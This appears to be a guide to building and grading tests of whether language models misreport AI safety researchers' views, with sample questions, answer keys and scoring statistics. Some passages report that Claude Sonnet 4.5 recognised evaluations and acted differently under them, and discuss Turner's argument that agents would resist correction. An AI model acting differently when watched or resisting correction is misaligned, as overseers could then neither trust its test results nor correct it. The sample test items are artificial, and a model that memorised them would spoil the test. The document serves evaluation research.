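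He repeated this in an interview with Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that July. Wiblin summarizes the old position as a hope that interpretability would fully reverse-engineer AI models. In the transcript, Nanda calls himself "a big convert to probes", which are simple tools that detect whether a model is using a particular concept. In a passage reprinted in *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he said that interpretability can't provide a guarantee that a model isn't deceiving people, but "I also don't think anything else is going to be able to provide it". He didn't want listeners to conclude that the field should shrink.

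By December his team had changed its work to match, as Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand. These were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behaviour, but simpler methods were better at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind.

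He was also impressed by a test at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected when it was being evaluated, which made its perfect safety results hard to trust. Researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt such as "you're in a test" with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test.

Nanda's team now judges its methods by whether they help with concrete tasks. He denied that it had switched entirely to applied work, because its members still follow their curiosity and aim to check after two weeks whether they have found something true and useful. A model's output is therefore wrong if it states that he has abandoned basic research, and outdated if it states that he still aims to reverse-engineer models completely.

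The bibliography entry for the May post, *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, has an abstract labelled as AI-generated. The abstract keeps Nanda's recommendation to combine several imperfect tools, but its opening sentence says that current interpretability research is unlikely to produce highly reliable methods. Nanda's own summary says this of current research "with interpretability or otherwise". Anyone who reads only the abstract's opening sentence could think that he expects some other approach to succeed.

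Alex Turner's change of mind concerns his own theorems. In the paper "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", he and his co-authors studied agents that always choose the best actions for a given reward function, a rule that scores outcomes. They proved that for most reward functions, under certain conditions, the best strategy keeps options open and avoids being switched off. For example, an agent might be able either to shut down, which leads to one outcome, or to keep running and choose among three others. If its reward function is equally likely to rank any of the four highest, it does best by staying on in three cases out of four.

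In the abstract of his thesis, Turner (2022) applied these results to real AI, writing that because most possible goals conflict with human ones, "the agent would very probably resist correction". He also extended the theorems to agents that don't choose perfectly, as long as people can redirect them towards different goals by changing, for example, the reward function.

Turner later wrote on his website, TurnTrout, that the first paper makes the "reward is the optimization target" mistake "super strongly". The mistake is to assume that a trained AI will try to obtain the reward its developers used in training. Reward shapes the AI's behaviour during training, but the finished system may pursue something else. Turner now considers the focus on perfectly optimal agents "misleading as an alignment frame".

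He did not say the proofs were wrong. He still likes the first paper and is proud of it, and he thinks the second, more general one "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents". He has added disclaimers to the first paper, so a checker should note which version they read. In September 2024 he added that he no longer felt "that doomy about technical agi alignment", and that most of the risk he still saw came from misuse. "Turner proved that AI will seek power" and "Turner has retracted his power-seeking theorems" are therefore both wrong.

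### When informed readers disagree

Two people who know these theorems well have disagreed about what they show. After Jannes Elstner wrote an account of them, another reader objected that they describe an average over many agents with different goals, which is weaker than a proof that any one agent will probably seek power. Elstner replied, "I don't agree with your summary", arguing that the most important part is the power-seeking itself, which Turner's second paper proves in an appendix. The other reader accepted that Elstner's remarks were correct under one of the two definitions of power they discussed, but still thought the theorems were weaker than they first seem.

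Elstner's reply quotes the sentences he rejects. In a plain-text copy without quotation formatting, one of those sentences comes straight after his words "I'm the author", so a model trained on that copy could attribute the other reader's view to him.

Progress depends on separating what Turner proved from what he concluded. The example with four outcomes supports the other reader about what he proved. The three-in-four result is a share of possible goals, and it equals the probability that a particular AI avoids shutdown only if training is equally likely to produce any of those goals. If training reliably produced the one goal that favours shutdown, the probability would be zero. In stating his conclusion, however, Turner's thesis abstract goes from "most reward functions" to what "the agent" would very probably do. A reader who thought Turner expected individual agents to resist correction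 had understood his 2022 conclusion correctly.

If a dispute remains after a checker has separated the questions and read the context, there are three options. The first is to accept several answers, which is reasonable when each fits the researcher's words and nothing else they have written rules it out. Asked about Turner's work on power-seeking, a model could describe the theorems as results about most goals, or report the conclusion he drew from them in 2022. Either answer should pass if the model makes clear which it is giving. "Turner proved that a trained AI will probably seek power" should fail because it presents his conclusion as part of the proof.

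The second option is to ask the researcher, which makes sense when the dispute is about what they meant and the answer would change a grade. Turner's website invites readers to email him. The question should quote the passage and ask what it means without suggesting a reading, since a busy person might simply accept it. The reply needs its own date because it records how the researcher explains the words now. It can't settle how clear the original words were. Yudkowsky's correction establishes that he didn't mean nuclear strikes, but a grader may still decide that an honest reader could have misunderstood the original.

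If nobody replies and every possible answer would be a guess, the checker should drop the question. "Does Turner think trained AI systems will probably seek power?" is a candidate. His 2022 abstract suggests yes, but he later criticized the assumptions behind that answer without giving a new one. The checker can often keep a narrower question, such as "What did Turner's 2022 thesis abstract conclude about correcting AI agents?", which has one answer that anyone can check. The checker should list the dropped questions and why it dropped them. The dropped questions are likely to be harder than the rest, so a model's score on the remaining ones will overstate how well it handles the questions people ask.

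## Writing test questions and grading the answers

A checker with a set of reference records can test a model by asking it about each one and grading the replies. If the questions resemble the ones people ask, the share of wrong answers estimates how often the model misreports researchers in ordinary use.

### Choosing the people and the questions

A test about Hinton, Yudkowsky and Amodei alone would make most models look more accurate than they are, because many pages repeat what those three have said. A better test would draw equal numbers of researchers from three groups: public figures such as Hinton, people well known within the field such as Christiano, and people such as Marks whose views appear in only a few posts. The results should include an error rate for each group, since an overall average depends on how many researchers from each group are in the test.

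Questions can also be too much alike. SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of short factual questions, had 119 on the founding dates of Colombian municipalities. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) kept one question per source page and removed near-duplicates. Among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all answered wrongly, to leave room for later models to improve. That is reasonable for comparing models, but it would exaggerate an estimate of how often they are wrong, so a checker who wants that estimate should choose among similar questions at random.

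Most questions should ask about probabilities, timelines and research agendas. The rest should cover researchers who gave no number, false premises, and views as of a past date. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses similar categories, including unknown answers, false premises and outdated information, to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Here is one sample question of each kind.

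| Kind | Question | Reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | In his April 2023 post on "doom", what chance did Paul Christiano give of most humans dying within ten years of powerful AI? | 20%, from any cause, including an AI takeover. Very rough. |
| Timeline | What was Eli Lifland's median year for AGI when *AI 2027* came out? | 2031 |
| Research agenda | In May 2025, what part did Neel Nanda think interpretability should play in making advanced AI safe? | One imperfect layer of defence among several. He expected neither it nor any other current approach to check a superintelligence very reliably, but he didn't want to give up on it. |
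| No number given | What probability of extinction did Samuel Marks give in his September 2026 post supporting Jacob Coxon? | None. He wrote that AI could cause extinction or similarly bad outcomes, possibly in the next few years. |
| False premise | To what year did AI Futures Project's 2025 model move the destruction of humanity? | To no year. The model forecasts AI capabilities, not whether or when AI destroys humanity. |
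| Fixed date | As of June 2024, what chance did Joseph Carlsmith give of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070? | Above 10%, stated in May 2022. His 2021 figure was about 5%. |

The question about Marks is limited to one post so that the checker doesn't have to search everything he has said. Asking about people who don't exist also avoids that search. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, researchers gave 57 models 200 made-up species names and told them they could answer "NA". The share of invented answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. A few questions about made-up researchers make a good control, but they are probably easier than the one about Marks, whose name a model may have read next to Hubinger's percentage.

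Newspapers are a good source of false premises for test questions. In its January 2026 post, AI Futures Project complained about a Guardian headline, "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* points out that the updated forecast doesn't try to predict whether or when AI might destroy humanity. A subtler question would ask why Kokotajlo's median was still 2027 when *AI 2027* came out. Lifland told AXRP that it wasn't, but the year is so familiar that a model could easily give reasons for it.

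Each question with a false premise needs a matching question with a true one, such as "To what year did Kokotajlo move his AGI median in February 2025?" (the answer is 2028). Otherwise a model that objects to every question would score well. Similarly, a model that always replies "she never gave a number" should lose more on the ordinary questions than it gains on questions like the one about Marks.

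### What each way of asking can show

A closed-book run is fair only for statements made before the training cutoff, so graders should report results for later statements separately. The run is weak evidence of how a chatbot that searches the web before answering would perform.

A search-assisted run is closer to how many people use these systems, but it measures the search engine and the web pages as well as the model. On *SimpleQA Verified*, scores became nearly perfect once models could use tools. Researchers' views are harder to look up, because headlines like Chen's get them wrong. The checker should save every page the model retrieved, to tell whether the model repeated an error on the page or misread a correct page.

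Open questions show what the model writes when nobody offers it an answer, so they are the only way to see how often it invents one. They are slow to grade. Multiple-choice questions take no time to grade, and well-chosen options also identify the error. The forum post *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* lists his figures with their events, and four of them make good options for the first sample question:

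- 11% (most humans die because of an AI takeover)
- 20% (most humans die, from any cause)
- 22% (AI takes over)
- 46% (humanity irreversibly messes up its future)

A model that picks 22% has identified the right person and post but the wrong event. To test for wrong-person errors, a checker can use other people's figures from a public list as answer options. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2023) reproduces Alexander's list, which gives 35% for Lifland. Every question also needs the option "he gave no figure", and this must be the correct answer to some questions.

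Multiple choice can inflate a model's score. The right answer is listed, so a model that would otherwise have invented a number may pick the true one. The model can also guess. With five options, a model that can answer 40% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 40% + 60%/5, or 52%, on average. Subtracting the 20% chance rate and dividing by the remaining 80% corrects for guessing, since (52 − 20)/80 is 40%. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* reports scores adjusted for guessing, and the lowest among its eight models was 19.0%.

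Asking the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, reveals guesses. If five attempts to state Lifland's median give four different years, the model doesn't know it. Five identical answers are much weaker evidence that it does, because a model that learned a popular mistake will repeat it every time. Models can also repeat an invention with different details. In *The model student*, GPT-4 described a scientific figure that didn't exist, and 9 of 24 repeats contained similar inventions.

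Repeats also make the score less noisy. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), where question difficulty is evenly spread, two answers per question cut the variance of the score by a third and four cut it by half. Further repeats can't cut it by more than two thirds in total, because the choice of questions also adds noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's wording is, unless people will use the model at that setting.

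The checker should report the model version, the date, whether search was on, and the reasoning setting, whichever way they ask the questions. The reasoning setting matters because Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them 24% worse at abstaining on average.

### The grading sheet

Marking an answer only right or wrong loses most of the information in it. The sheet below has six separate marks, followed by the error type. The examples that follow apply it to four made-up answers to the question about Carlsmith as of June 2024.

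- Answer A: "Above 10%, as a rough personal estimate. He gave that figure in May 2022, in a note in his report's abstract, which had first put it at about 5%."
- Answer B: "About 5%, according to his 2021 report on power-seeking AI."
- Answer C: "In May 2022, in his report's abstract, he put the chance that AI kills everyone by 2070 above 10%."
- Answer D: "Open Philanthropy put it at 10%."

| Field | Reference record | A | B | C | D |
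|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Carlsmith, for himself | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Event and period | Humanity permanently loses nearly all its power to AI, by 2070 | Right | Right | **Wrong** | Right |
| Number or range | Above 10% | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| Date | May 2022 | Right | Wrong | Right | Missing |
| Conditions and warnings | Rough and unstable | Right | Missing | Missing | Missing |
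| Source | Note in the report's abstract | Right | Right | Right | Missing |
| **Error type** | | None | Outdated view | Changed event | Wrong person, lost hedge |

A hurried grader will pass answer C, since the name, number, date and source are all correct. But Carlsmith was estimating the chance that people lose power for good, which they could survive. Answer D has two errors. Carlsmith wrote the report for an Open Philanthropy project, but in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* he says it gives his personal "(rough, unstable)" views, not the organisation's. The answer also gives a lower limit as an exact figure.

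Answers B and D get the event right even though they don't mention it, because it is already in the question. Haas and colleagues likewise tell their grader not to penalize an answer for omitting what the question makes obvious.

To pass, an answer needs the right person, event and number. It also needs a date if the view has changed, and any condition or warning that keeps readers from misunderstanding the number. Answer A would pass even without the word "rough", because "above 10%" is clearly not a precise figure. The source gets a separate mark and doesn't decide the grade, because a model can give a correct answer but cite the wrong page. A wrong citation is still worth reporting in a search-assisted run, since the user may rely on it.

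The grader classifies an error by where the wrong detail came from. For Answer B, the grader looks up 5% in Carlsmith's records, finds it in the record that ended in May 2022, and marks an outdated view. If the number isn't in his records but someone else gave it in answer to the same question, it is most likely a wrong-person error. If nobody gave it, the grader marks an invented view, even if the number looks like a garbled version of a real estimate, such as 12% for 22%.

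### Marking ranges and rounded numbers

A range in a reference record can mean that the speaker was unsure or that the grader will accept nearby numbers. For example, Haas and colleagues give 8,282 as the number of UN Volunteers in 2019 and accept any answer from 8,199 to 8,365. If a checker entered Hinton's "10 to 20%" in the same way, the grader would accept "14%", although Hinton never said 14%. The record should therefore keep the speaker's range and the grader's tolerance in separate fields.

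If the reference is Hinton's "10 to 20%", then "15%" and "up to 20%" are both lost hedges. "10 to 25%" is also wrong, though not by much, because Hinton didn't give 25% as the upper end. To measure the error, a checker can divide the width of the overlap between the two ranges by the total width they cover. This gives 10/15, or 0.67, for 10–25% and 10/45, or 0.22, for 5–50%. The figure can go beside the grade but shouldn't replace it, because two ranges can overlap a good deal and still leave readers with different impressions.

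Grading instructions need a separate rule for correct answers that are lower limits. Under Haas and colleagues' instructions, a reply of "more than 50k" to a question with an exact answer counts as not attempted. For Hubinger, "more than 10%" is the complete answer, but a model grader with those instructions might not accept it.

A rounding tolerance in percentage points fails near 0 and 100. It would accept 99% for Yampolskiy's 99.999999%, because the two are only about one point apart. A safer rule is to compare the smaller of two probabilities, that the event happens or that it doesn't, and allow a relative error of at most 10%. "About half" then passes for Christiano's 46%, and 99% fails for Yampolskiy's figure. "20%" also passes for Christiano's 22% chance of a takeover, but 20% is also his figure for most humans dying, so the grader has to check which event the answer refers to.

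For timelines, the answer should be as precise as the speaker was. If the speaker said "late 2029", an answer of "2029" is acceptable but "2030" is not. The record also has to show whether the year is a median or the most likely year, since AI Futures Project lists the two separately. An answer that describes Lifland's 2031 as "the year he thinks most likely" is wrong on the number field.

### Giving points for "I don't know"

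Plain accuracy gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that always guesses has an advantage. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues recommend a different rule in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The checker picks a confidence threshold t, and the model should answer only if its confidence is above t. A correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1−t).

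At t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 preprint *Why Language Models Hallucinate* mistakenly lists 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) If a model is 80% sure, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 60%, the expected score is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining have the same expected score.

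Here are two made-up models that have each answered 100 questions.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 40 |
| Wrong | 45 | 5 |
| "I don't know" | 5 | 55 |
| **Accuracy** | **50%** | **40%** |
| Score at t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | 5 | 35 |
| **Score at t = 0.75 (penalty 3)** | **−85** | **25** |
| Score at t = 0.9 (penalty 9) | −355 | −5 |

Model X has the higher accuracy, but at t = 0.75 it scores far below Model Y and would have scored higher by answering no questions. Model Y is ahead at any threshold above 0.2. Its score drops just below zero at t = 0.9 because only 89% of its attempts (40 of 45) were right. The ranking of real models can also depend on whether wrong answers are penalized. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, o4-mini was right slightly more often than gpt-5-thinking-mini on SimpleQA (24% against 22%) but wrong much more often (75% against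 26%).

The threshold should depend on what the answers are for. Someone who is just curious might accept t = 0.5, while a reporter about to print a researcher's p(doom) needs 0.9 or more. Each question should also state the rule, ending with something like "Answer only if you are more than 75% sure. A wrong answer loses 3 points, a right one earns 1, and 'I don't know' earns 0." The checker then has to rerun the test for each threshold, because the stated penalty may change the model's answers. The table above reuses one set of answers, so it is only an illustration.

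Models may not follow the instruction. The four leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but all four still scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train models on stated thresholds, after which the rate of invented answers hardly changed with the threshold. Running the test at two thresholds shows whether a model adjusts to them. One run should omit the rule, since ordinary users almost never state one.

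When a question asks for a researcher's probability estimate, "I don't know" and "she hasn't given one" are both abstentions, but they need different scores. "I don't know" always scores 0, but "she hasn't given one" is a claim about the researcher, so it scores 1 if she gave no number and loses 3 if she did. *SimpleQA Verified* makes the same distinction in its grading instructions, which mark "Barack Obama does not have any children" as incorrect and a reply that the model can't find the information as not attempted.

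Graders should also report results separately for questions about people who gave no number. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that, in five fairly small models, the signals that an answer was wrong differed from the signals that a question had no answer. A model that reliably answers "I don't know" when it can't recall Lifland's median may still make up a figure for Marks, who gave none.

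A hedged reply such as "I'm not sure, but I think 5%" counts as an answer because it gives one number. "It could be 5%, 10% or 50%" counts as an abstention, because otherwise a model could earn points by listing guesses. Questions about Hinton's estimate need an exception, since he did give two figures.

The rule penalizes every error equally, although an invented probability is usually worse than a missing "roughly". Kalai and colleagues admit this limitation. A checker could give each type of error its own penalty, but the sizes of the penalties would be arbitrary. Printing a count of each type beside the score is more informative.

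### How precise the result is

Suppose a model gets 60 of 200 questions wrong, an error rate of 30%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/200), or about 3.2 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±6 points, so the true rate is probably between 24% and 36%.

If a test has ten questions about each of 20 researchers, the results won't be independent. A model trained on a lot of text about Christiano will tend to get all ten of his questions right, and one that confuses Lifland with Kokotajlo may miss several of Lifland's. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how strongly the results for the same person are correlated. At 0 they are unrelated, and at 1 all ten are right or all ten are wrong. The correlation multiplies the variance of the average score by 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of questions per person. *GYROval*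 (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, takes this formula from survey sampling.

With ρ = 0.2, the factor is 1 + 0.2 × 9 = 2.8. The interval widens by a factor of √2.8, about 1.67, to ±11 points, so the true rate could be from 19% to 41%. The 200 questions give about as much information as 71 independent ones. The 0.2 is an assumption, and the checker should estimate ρ from the results. The effect can be larger in real tests. Miller found that allowing for related questions tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test.

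Adding people helps far more than adding questions about the same people.

| Design (30% errors, ρ = 0.2) | Questions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 researchers, 10 questions each | 200 | ±10.6 points |
| 20 researchers, 20 questions each | 400 | ±9.8 points |
| 100 researchers, 2 questions each | 200 | ±7.0 points |

Even ±11 is somewhat too narrow for 20 researchers, because the usual methods of estimating clustered errors from data need about 50 groups. According to *GYROval*, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time when there are 11 to 20 groups. For small tests with related questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that gives each group its own success rate.

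Comparing two models is harder than measuring one. Suppose one model gets 30% wrong and the other 25% on the same 200 independent questions. If a checker treats the two results as separate, the 5-point difference has an interval of about ±9 points. Miller recommends subtracting the scores question by question, which removes the noise from questions that are hard for both models. If the models' results have a correlation of 0.5, the interval shrinks to about ±6 points, which still includes zero. Without pairing, a checker would need about 1,250 questions for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this calculation and also handles clustering and comparisons among many models.

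Repeated answers to the same question don't count as extra questions. A checker who asks 200 questions five times each should average the five scores for each question, then analyze the 200 averages rather than the 1,000 individual answers.

### Checking a model that grades

Ten models answering 200 questions five times each produce 10,000 answers, too many for most people to read. Evaluators usually give another language model the question, the reference answer and the reply, and ask it for a grade. This works well on simple facts. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced SimpleQA, reports a manual check of 300 graded answers that found two disagreements with the model grader. Answer C above is harder to grade than a birth date because it matches the record in almost everything except what the number means.

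To check the grader, people grade a sample of the same answers without seeing its marks. They then measure the grader's sensitivity, which is the share of right answers it accepts, and its specificity, which is the share of wrong answers it rejects. The overall rate of agreement can be high even when one of these is low. If 90% of the answers in the sample are right, a grader that accepts everything agrees with people 90% of the time.

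Suppose a model answers 70% of the questions correctly, and the grader accepts 95% of the right answers but, because it overlooks changed events, also 30% of the wrong ones. The reported accuracy will be 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.30, or 75.5%, so an error rate of 30% appears as 24.5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for this with an old formula from medical screening:

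true accuracy = (reported accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.755 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.455/0.65, or 70%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because the sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. If people graded 100 right and 100 wrong answers to estimate them, the interval for a test of 200 independent questions is about ±11 points. It would have been ±6 if they had spent that time grading the 200 test answers instead. A model grader is therefore a poor choice for a single run of 200 questions. It becomes worthwhile when there are thousands of answers and the same hand-graded sample can be used to correct the grades of many of them.

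One sample may not work for several tested models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends that anyone who shares a sample between models justify doing so and report how much the grader's quality differs between them. A grader might be strict with short answers and lenient with long, well-written ones, which would make a model that writes at length seem better than it is.

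The human grades need checking too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that when people mislabel answers, the sensitivity and specificity measure agreement with those people instead of correctness. Two people should grade the sample separately, settle disagreements by rereading the original statement, and report how often they disagreed.

Haas and colleagues found their grader's weak points by having it grade each answer ten times at a high temperature and then reading the answers whose grades varied most. It had trouble with replies that corrected an assumption in the question, gave an approximate number, claimed that the information didn't exist, or partly refused to answer. All four will be common in a test about researchers' views. The grader should therefore fill in every field of the sheet, and people should read every answer in which the number is right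 but its grade for the event is uncertain.

### Keeping the answers current

Questions about what a person thought as of a past date stay valid unless somebody finds an overlooked statement, but questions about what a person thinks now can go out of date within weeks. For example, after Lifland and colleagues published their August 2026 update, a reference answer from July had the wrong date and lacked a condition.

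The checker should search for newer statements from the researcher just before every run. If the researcher's view has changed, the question gets a new reference answer. The old question is still useful with "as of July 2026" added to it.

If a researcher's view changes, answers that a model gave before the change should keep their grades, because they were correct when given. A closed-book model's grading sheet needs another column showing whether an outdated answer was still current at the model's training cutoff. If it was, the model had learned the view correctly, though a user who asks today will get the wrong answer.

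Every version of the test should have a number, and comparisons between models should use the same version. Otherwise a model tested in December could score worse than one tested in June only because several researchers had changed their minds. Keeping some questions private is also wise. Once a test is online, its reference answers can end up in training data, and a later model may then correctly give Lifland's median as 2031 without being more accurate about researchers the test left out.

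## How often models get people's views wrong

No published study appears to measure how often language models misreport the views of alignment researchers. Anyone who wants that rate has to run a test or estimate it from research on similar tasks. That research covers politicians, people whose quotations are well known, and people quoted in legal documents or the news. Its error rates range from about 2% to more than 70%, largely because the tasks differ so much.

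### The nearest evidence about this field

Language models wrote the text of Longterm Wiki, an online encyclopedia about AI safety and related causes. A program compares the wiki's records with outside sources. *All Source Checks* lists the results for 10,239 records, and the latest checks are dated April 2026.

| Result | Records |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | 7,562 |
| Partly confirmed (by subtraction) | 1,194 |
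| Contradicted by the source | 141 |
| Outdated | 28 |
| Impossible to verify | 1,314 |

The site reports an accuracy rate of 98%. It divides the confirmed records by the sum of the confirmed, contradicted and outdated ones, which leaves out the partly confirmed records. Counting those as wrong lowers the rate to 85%. How these records are counted would matter a lot for researchers' views, because a sentence that kept someone's number but dropped the condition attached to it would probably be rated partly confirmed.

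The listed records are mainly citations, publications and staff positions, and the site doesn't report statements about people's opinions separately. A model also did at least some of the checking. According to Longterm Wiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* page, Anthropic's small model Haiku 4.5 confirmed a record that describes him as, among other things, a "prominent AI doomer". A source can support that label without including any statement by Yudkowsky about how likely doom is.

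Herb Lin, a specialist in cyber policy, ran an early test on himself. He asked ChatGPT "what does herb lin believe about phishing" and annotated the conversation. The reply described him as a well-known cybersecurity expert and included a disclaimer that ChatGPT had no access to his personal beliefs about phishing, followed by "some insights" anyway. In *Errors From ChatGPT*, Lin writes that he had thought the misinformation might be minor but found that it wasn't. One person's experience with an old version can't establish an error rate. But Lin was better placed than any outside checker to spot errors because he knew what he believed, and an alignment researcher could repeat his test in a few minutes.

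A much larger collection of documented views covers American public figures, but it can't show how often models get those views wrong. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, took positions from OnTheIssues, a website that works out where politicians stand from their speeches, votes and policy decisions. They asked two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to label the positions as "support", "oppose", "neutral" or "unsure", and removed the ones that the models got wrong. They also excluded every case in which a politician was neutral or had no opinion, which is where a model would be most likely to invent one. The final dataset has 2,178 positions held by 261 people.

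Cao and colleagues tested whether an attacker could change the view that a model attributes to someone. They edited Mistral so that it would say Kamala Harris supports an absolute right to gun ownership. The edited model said this, but then described her work on gun control, which undermined the claim. When also asked for evidence, though, edited models produced evidence that matched the false view. A grader therefore shouldn't treat supporting detail in a closed-book answer as a sign that the view is real, because a model can make up dates and speeches as easily as the view itself.

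### Putting the right name to the words

A model can have memorized a statement and still attribute it to the wrong person. Berman, Chang and colleagues tested this in *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) by giving 11 models quotations of 5 to 30 words and asking who wrote them. One of their two datasets has 7,964 quotations by 2,968 authors, divided equally among White men, White women, Black men and Black women. The other has 7,656 quotations by 3,324 authors, divided equally among Asian, Black, Latino and White authors.

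Given only the quotation, the best models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right author about 25–27% of the time on the first dataset and 21–23% on the second. More than half of the models scored below 10% on both.

The models' low accuracy matters because they did not mostly decline to answer. Berman and colleagues also report how often each model gave no name, so the share of wrong names can be calculated by subtraction. These are the figures for three of the models on the first dataset.

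| Model | Right author | Wrong author | No author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.7% | 60.3% | 13.0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22.5% | 66.5% | 11.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.7% | 72.8% | 25.5% |

When GPT-5.1 named somebody, it named the wrong person about seven times in ten. If each wrong answer had lost a model one point, all three models would have scored below zero, which is the score for always replying "I don't know". The prompt, though, didn't mention a penalty or invite the models to abstain. Berman and colleagues also turned reasoning off, or used its lowest setting where they couldn't turn it off, so results may differ for people who leave it on.

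The 60% figure doesn't apply well to alignment researchers. In this test, models see a quotation and name its speaker, whereas people usually name a researcher and ask for their view. Identifying the speaker should also be easier for a sentence about p(doom), which has perhaps a hundred likely speakers, than for a line about love or courage, which could be by almost anyone. But a researcher's forum comment may appear on only one website, while a well-known quotation may appear on hundreds.

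The effect of fame should carry over better. Across models, accuracy rose with the number of Google results for the author's name, and the correlation was strongest in the best models. A model should therefore do better on Hinton than on Samuel Marks, and switching to a stronger model may help more with Hinton.

The models' accuracy also varied with the author's race and gender. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right about White men's quotations roughly ten percentage points more often than about any other group's, and accuracy was lowest for Black women's quotations. On the second dataset, nine of the 11 models were at least twice as accurate for White authors as for Latino or Asian authors.

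The gap probably doesn't come from how often these authors or their words appeared in the models' training data. Berman and colleagues had matched the authors across groups by their number of Google results. They then counted the authors' names in Dolma, an open collection of text for training models, and the counts gave a similar ranking of fame. In a sample of 3,188 quotations, the number of search results containing both the author's name and the full quotation was also similar for all four groups. One weakness is that most of the race labels came from two language models that agreed with each other, although a manual check of 200 authors found only two wrong labels.

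There are too few alignment researchers to copy this design. A tester can still list the errors by person to see whether the researchers whose views a model repeatedly misreports have anything in common besides being little known.

Models also rarely abstain on tests of general knowledge. OpenAI's o4-mini left only about 1% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, released a harder test called AA-Omniscience, with 6,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, and scores run from −100 to 100. At the test's release, only three models scored above zero, and the best of them, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8.

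Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out the same month, answered slightly more than half of the questions correctly, the most of any model tested. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of abstaining. These scores are almost a year old, and newer models may well be better at abstaining when they don't know the answer. The questions also have a single fixed answer, unlike many questions about someone's p(doom).

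### When the model has the original words

Berman and colleagues repeated their test with five quotations and their authors added to each question, always including the quotation being asked about and the right name. Accuracy became nearly perfect. This is the best case for a search-assisted answer, because a real search can miss the right page or return one with the wrong name.

The wording of the prompt still made a difference. When it asked for a short summary of the context in which the quotation was written, but not for the author, GPT-5.1 failed to give the right name only about 4% of the time on the first dataset. GPT-OSS-120B failed for 15% of White men's quotations and 26% of Black women's. Without the added quotations, GPT-5.1 gave no name for 47% of White men's quotations and 64% of Black women's. Berman and colleagues don't claim that a summary has to name the author, but a summary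 without a name is of little use to someone who wants to know who holds a view. Adding "mentioning the author if relevant" to the prompt brought accuracy close to perfect when the answer was supplied.

A news article is harder to read than a list of quotations because several people speak in it and the reporter paraphrases some of them. Santa Clara University's *LLM Benchmark Performance Report* (2026) describes a test of whether models can find the statements an article attributes to somebody. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 80% accuracy. The university's *Detecting Journalistic Sourcing at Scale* adds that the test uses 646 annotations in 43 articles. The models got the speakers' names, titles and types right 80–93% of the time, but the best score for identifying why a reporter had included a speaker was 56%.

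Both leading models in that test are now old. Still, the pattern fits the articles that reported Hubinger's post. A model that reads one of those articles would probably get the names right, but it could miss a statement, or miss that the reporter quoted someone as a critic of the estimate.

### Opinions that lose their owner

Even a model that reads a document correctly can report someone's opinion as fact. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this when they tested three tools on research a reporter might do. They collected 300 documents about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States (150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers). They wrote five requests, from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a specific one about testimony in particular court cases, and gave the tools 10, 100 or all 300 documents.

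One of the researchers then read every response sentence by sentence and marked anything the documents didn't support. Of 40 responses, 12 (30%) contained at least one such hallucination. The rate was 40% for both ChatGPT (with GPT-5) and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 13% for NotebookLM, a Google tool that cites passages from the documents a user uploads.

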